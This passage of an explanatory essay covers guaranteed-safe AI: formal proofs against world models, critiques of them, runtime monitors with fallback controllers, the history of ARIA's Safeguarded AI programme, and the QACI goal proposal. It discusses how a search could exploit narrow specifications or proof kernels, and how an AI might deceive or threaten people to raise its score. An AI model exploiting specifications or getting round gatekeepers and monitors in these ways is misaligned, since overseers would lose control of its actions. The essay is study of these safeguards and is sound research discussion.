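*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a similar, older doubt from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who argued that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant "when physics next gets revised". Dalrymple and colleagues think this can be managed by proving that a system stays within conditions where current theories are reliable. But they accept the point about starting conditions. Even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer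 depends on facts about human cells.

Supporters of verification can answer part of the critique by choosing narrower domains. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with a computer that nobody can enter without valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues also list DNA synthesis machines that cannot make certain pathogens. Writing a rule against making any sequence on a fixed list takes far less knowledge of biology than writing a rule against making anything harmful. However, a search for a harmful sequence could satisfy the narrower rule by looking outside the list.

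Another reply is to make the world model conservative. It can contain a set of possible behaviours instead of a prediction of what people will do, and the verifier can require the design to be safe under all of them. This protects against every behaviour in the set, but too large a set can leave no acceptable design. If the reservoir's world model allowed rivers to add 50 centimetres an hour indefinitely, no controller could pass, because the gate removes only 40. The search would be correct to return nothing, but the operators would still have to run the reservoir and would be tempted to relax the assumption.

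Some properties can be specified almost completely. For a program translated from one language to another, the specification can be that both versions behave identically. Sometimes a whole system is easier to specify than its parts. For example, it is easier to define a collision between a self-driving car and another object than to define correct recognition of every object in a camera image.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Testing does share this weakness, but making assumptions explicit does not make them accurate enough for the high confidence that Dalrymple and colleagues want. They also argue that an AI would need an accurate world model to carry out dangerous plans reliably, so such models must be possible. But the AI's model might be in a form that no human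 could check.

Their proposal adds other safeguards to the proof. A monitor would check during operation whether events still fit the world model, and if they did not, a simpler backup would take over. People could also approve the system for a short period at a time, since proving a design safe for a day is easier than proving it safe for ever. Monitoring would detect the rivers exceeding 30 centimetres an hour, but it would help only if the backup could still prevent a flood, and the second reservoir controller leaves the backup almost no time to do so.

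Dickson's argument is therefore much stronger against guarantees about open-ended agents in human society than against guarantees about software, where the "world" is another precisely defined machine.

### What happened to the Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice has moved in the same direction. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with David Dalrymple as director. The programme originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI workflow that would let a system control something like an energy network only with a proof certificate. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's current budget as £59 million.

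In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why the agency had cancelled the part of the programme meant to develop specialised AI for this workflow. General AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities he needed would arrive anyway. The £18 million set aside for that part went to tools for writing specifications and checking proofs. Dalrymple also hoped AI companies would train models on these tools, because a proof kernel is much harder to exploit than a set of test cases. Exploiting a kernel is still possible, as the soundness bugs that Lean fixed in 2026 show.

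Nora Ammann later replaced Dalrymple as director. In May 2026, she set out a new plan in *Safeguarded AI* for the programme, which is due to end in late 2027. She wrote that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA also acknowledged that high-risk AI had become openly available, contrary to one of the programme's original assumptions. A gatekeeper gives limited protection if people can use the same AI without it.

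The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and is funding eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a further call offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, with proposals due by 31 October 2026. This narrower aim has a good precedent in an earlier American military programme, where formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

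As AI takes over more of the proof work, Ammann expects the risk to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions, so part of the new plan is to help people audit them. People who receive a proof must also be able to confirm that it applies to the system in front of them. She leaves open how much AI can help if it is itself unreliable.

### Goals meant to survive unlimited search

Most of these proposals limit what a system may do and leave someone else to specify its main goal. Tamsin Leake, an AI alignment researcher, has tried to write a goal that would be safe to give even to an AI with unlimited ability to optimise it. Her proposal is QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval).

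Someone stores a long, unique piece of data called the question, works for a fixed period such as a week, and stores an answer. The formal goal refers to what that person would have answered if the question had been different. In one of these imagined weeks, the person could receive a hard problem, make some progress and leave notes to be used in another imagined week. A long chain of such weeks could allow far more thought than any real team could manage and produce a full description of what the AI should aim for.

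This is attractive because the AI could not improve its score by deceiving or threatening anyone. The week lies in the past, and the imagined answers are mathematical facts that no action can change. The AI could act on its best estimate of those answers without calculating them exactly, much as people can estimate a sum before finishing it.

Critics doubt that the definition picks out the right week. It locates the question and answer inside a mathematical description of the world by giving simpler possible worlds more weight. This makes it vulnerable to the malign prior argument, because a simulated copy of the data in a simpler universe might get more weight than the original. Using longer data prevents accidental matches, but it doesn't stop agents from copying the data on purpose.

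The imagined people are also part of the specification. If the chain of notes went wrong after a thousand weeks, through a misunderstanding or because someone became convinced of a terrible idea, the AI would pursue the result just as it would a good one. People could test short chains but could not inspect the final answer of a very long one before relying on it.

A more immediate objection is that nobody knows how to build an AI that pursues a goal written as a formula. Current training methods reward behaviour, which does not determine which goal the AI pursues. A proof that a design pursued QACI would solve that part of the problem, but it would need a formal definition of what it means for a program to pursue a goal, and the search could exploit that definition too.
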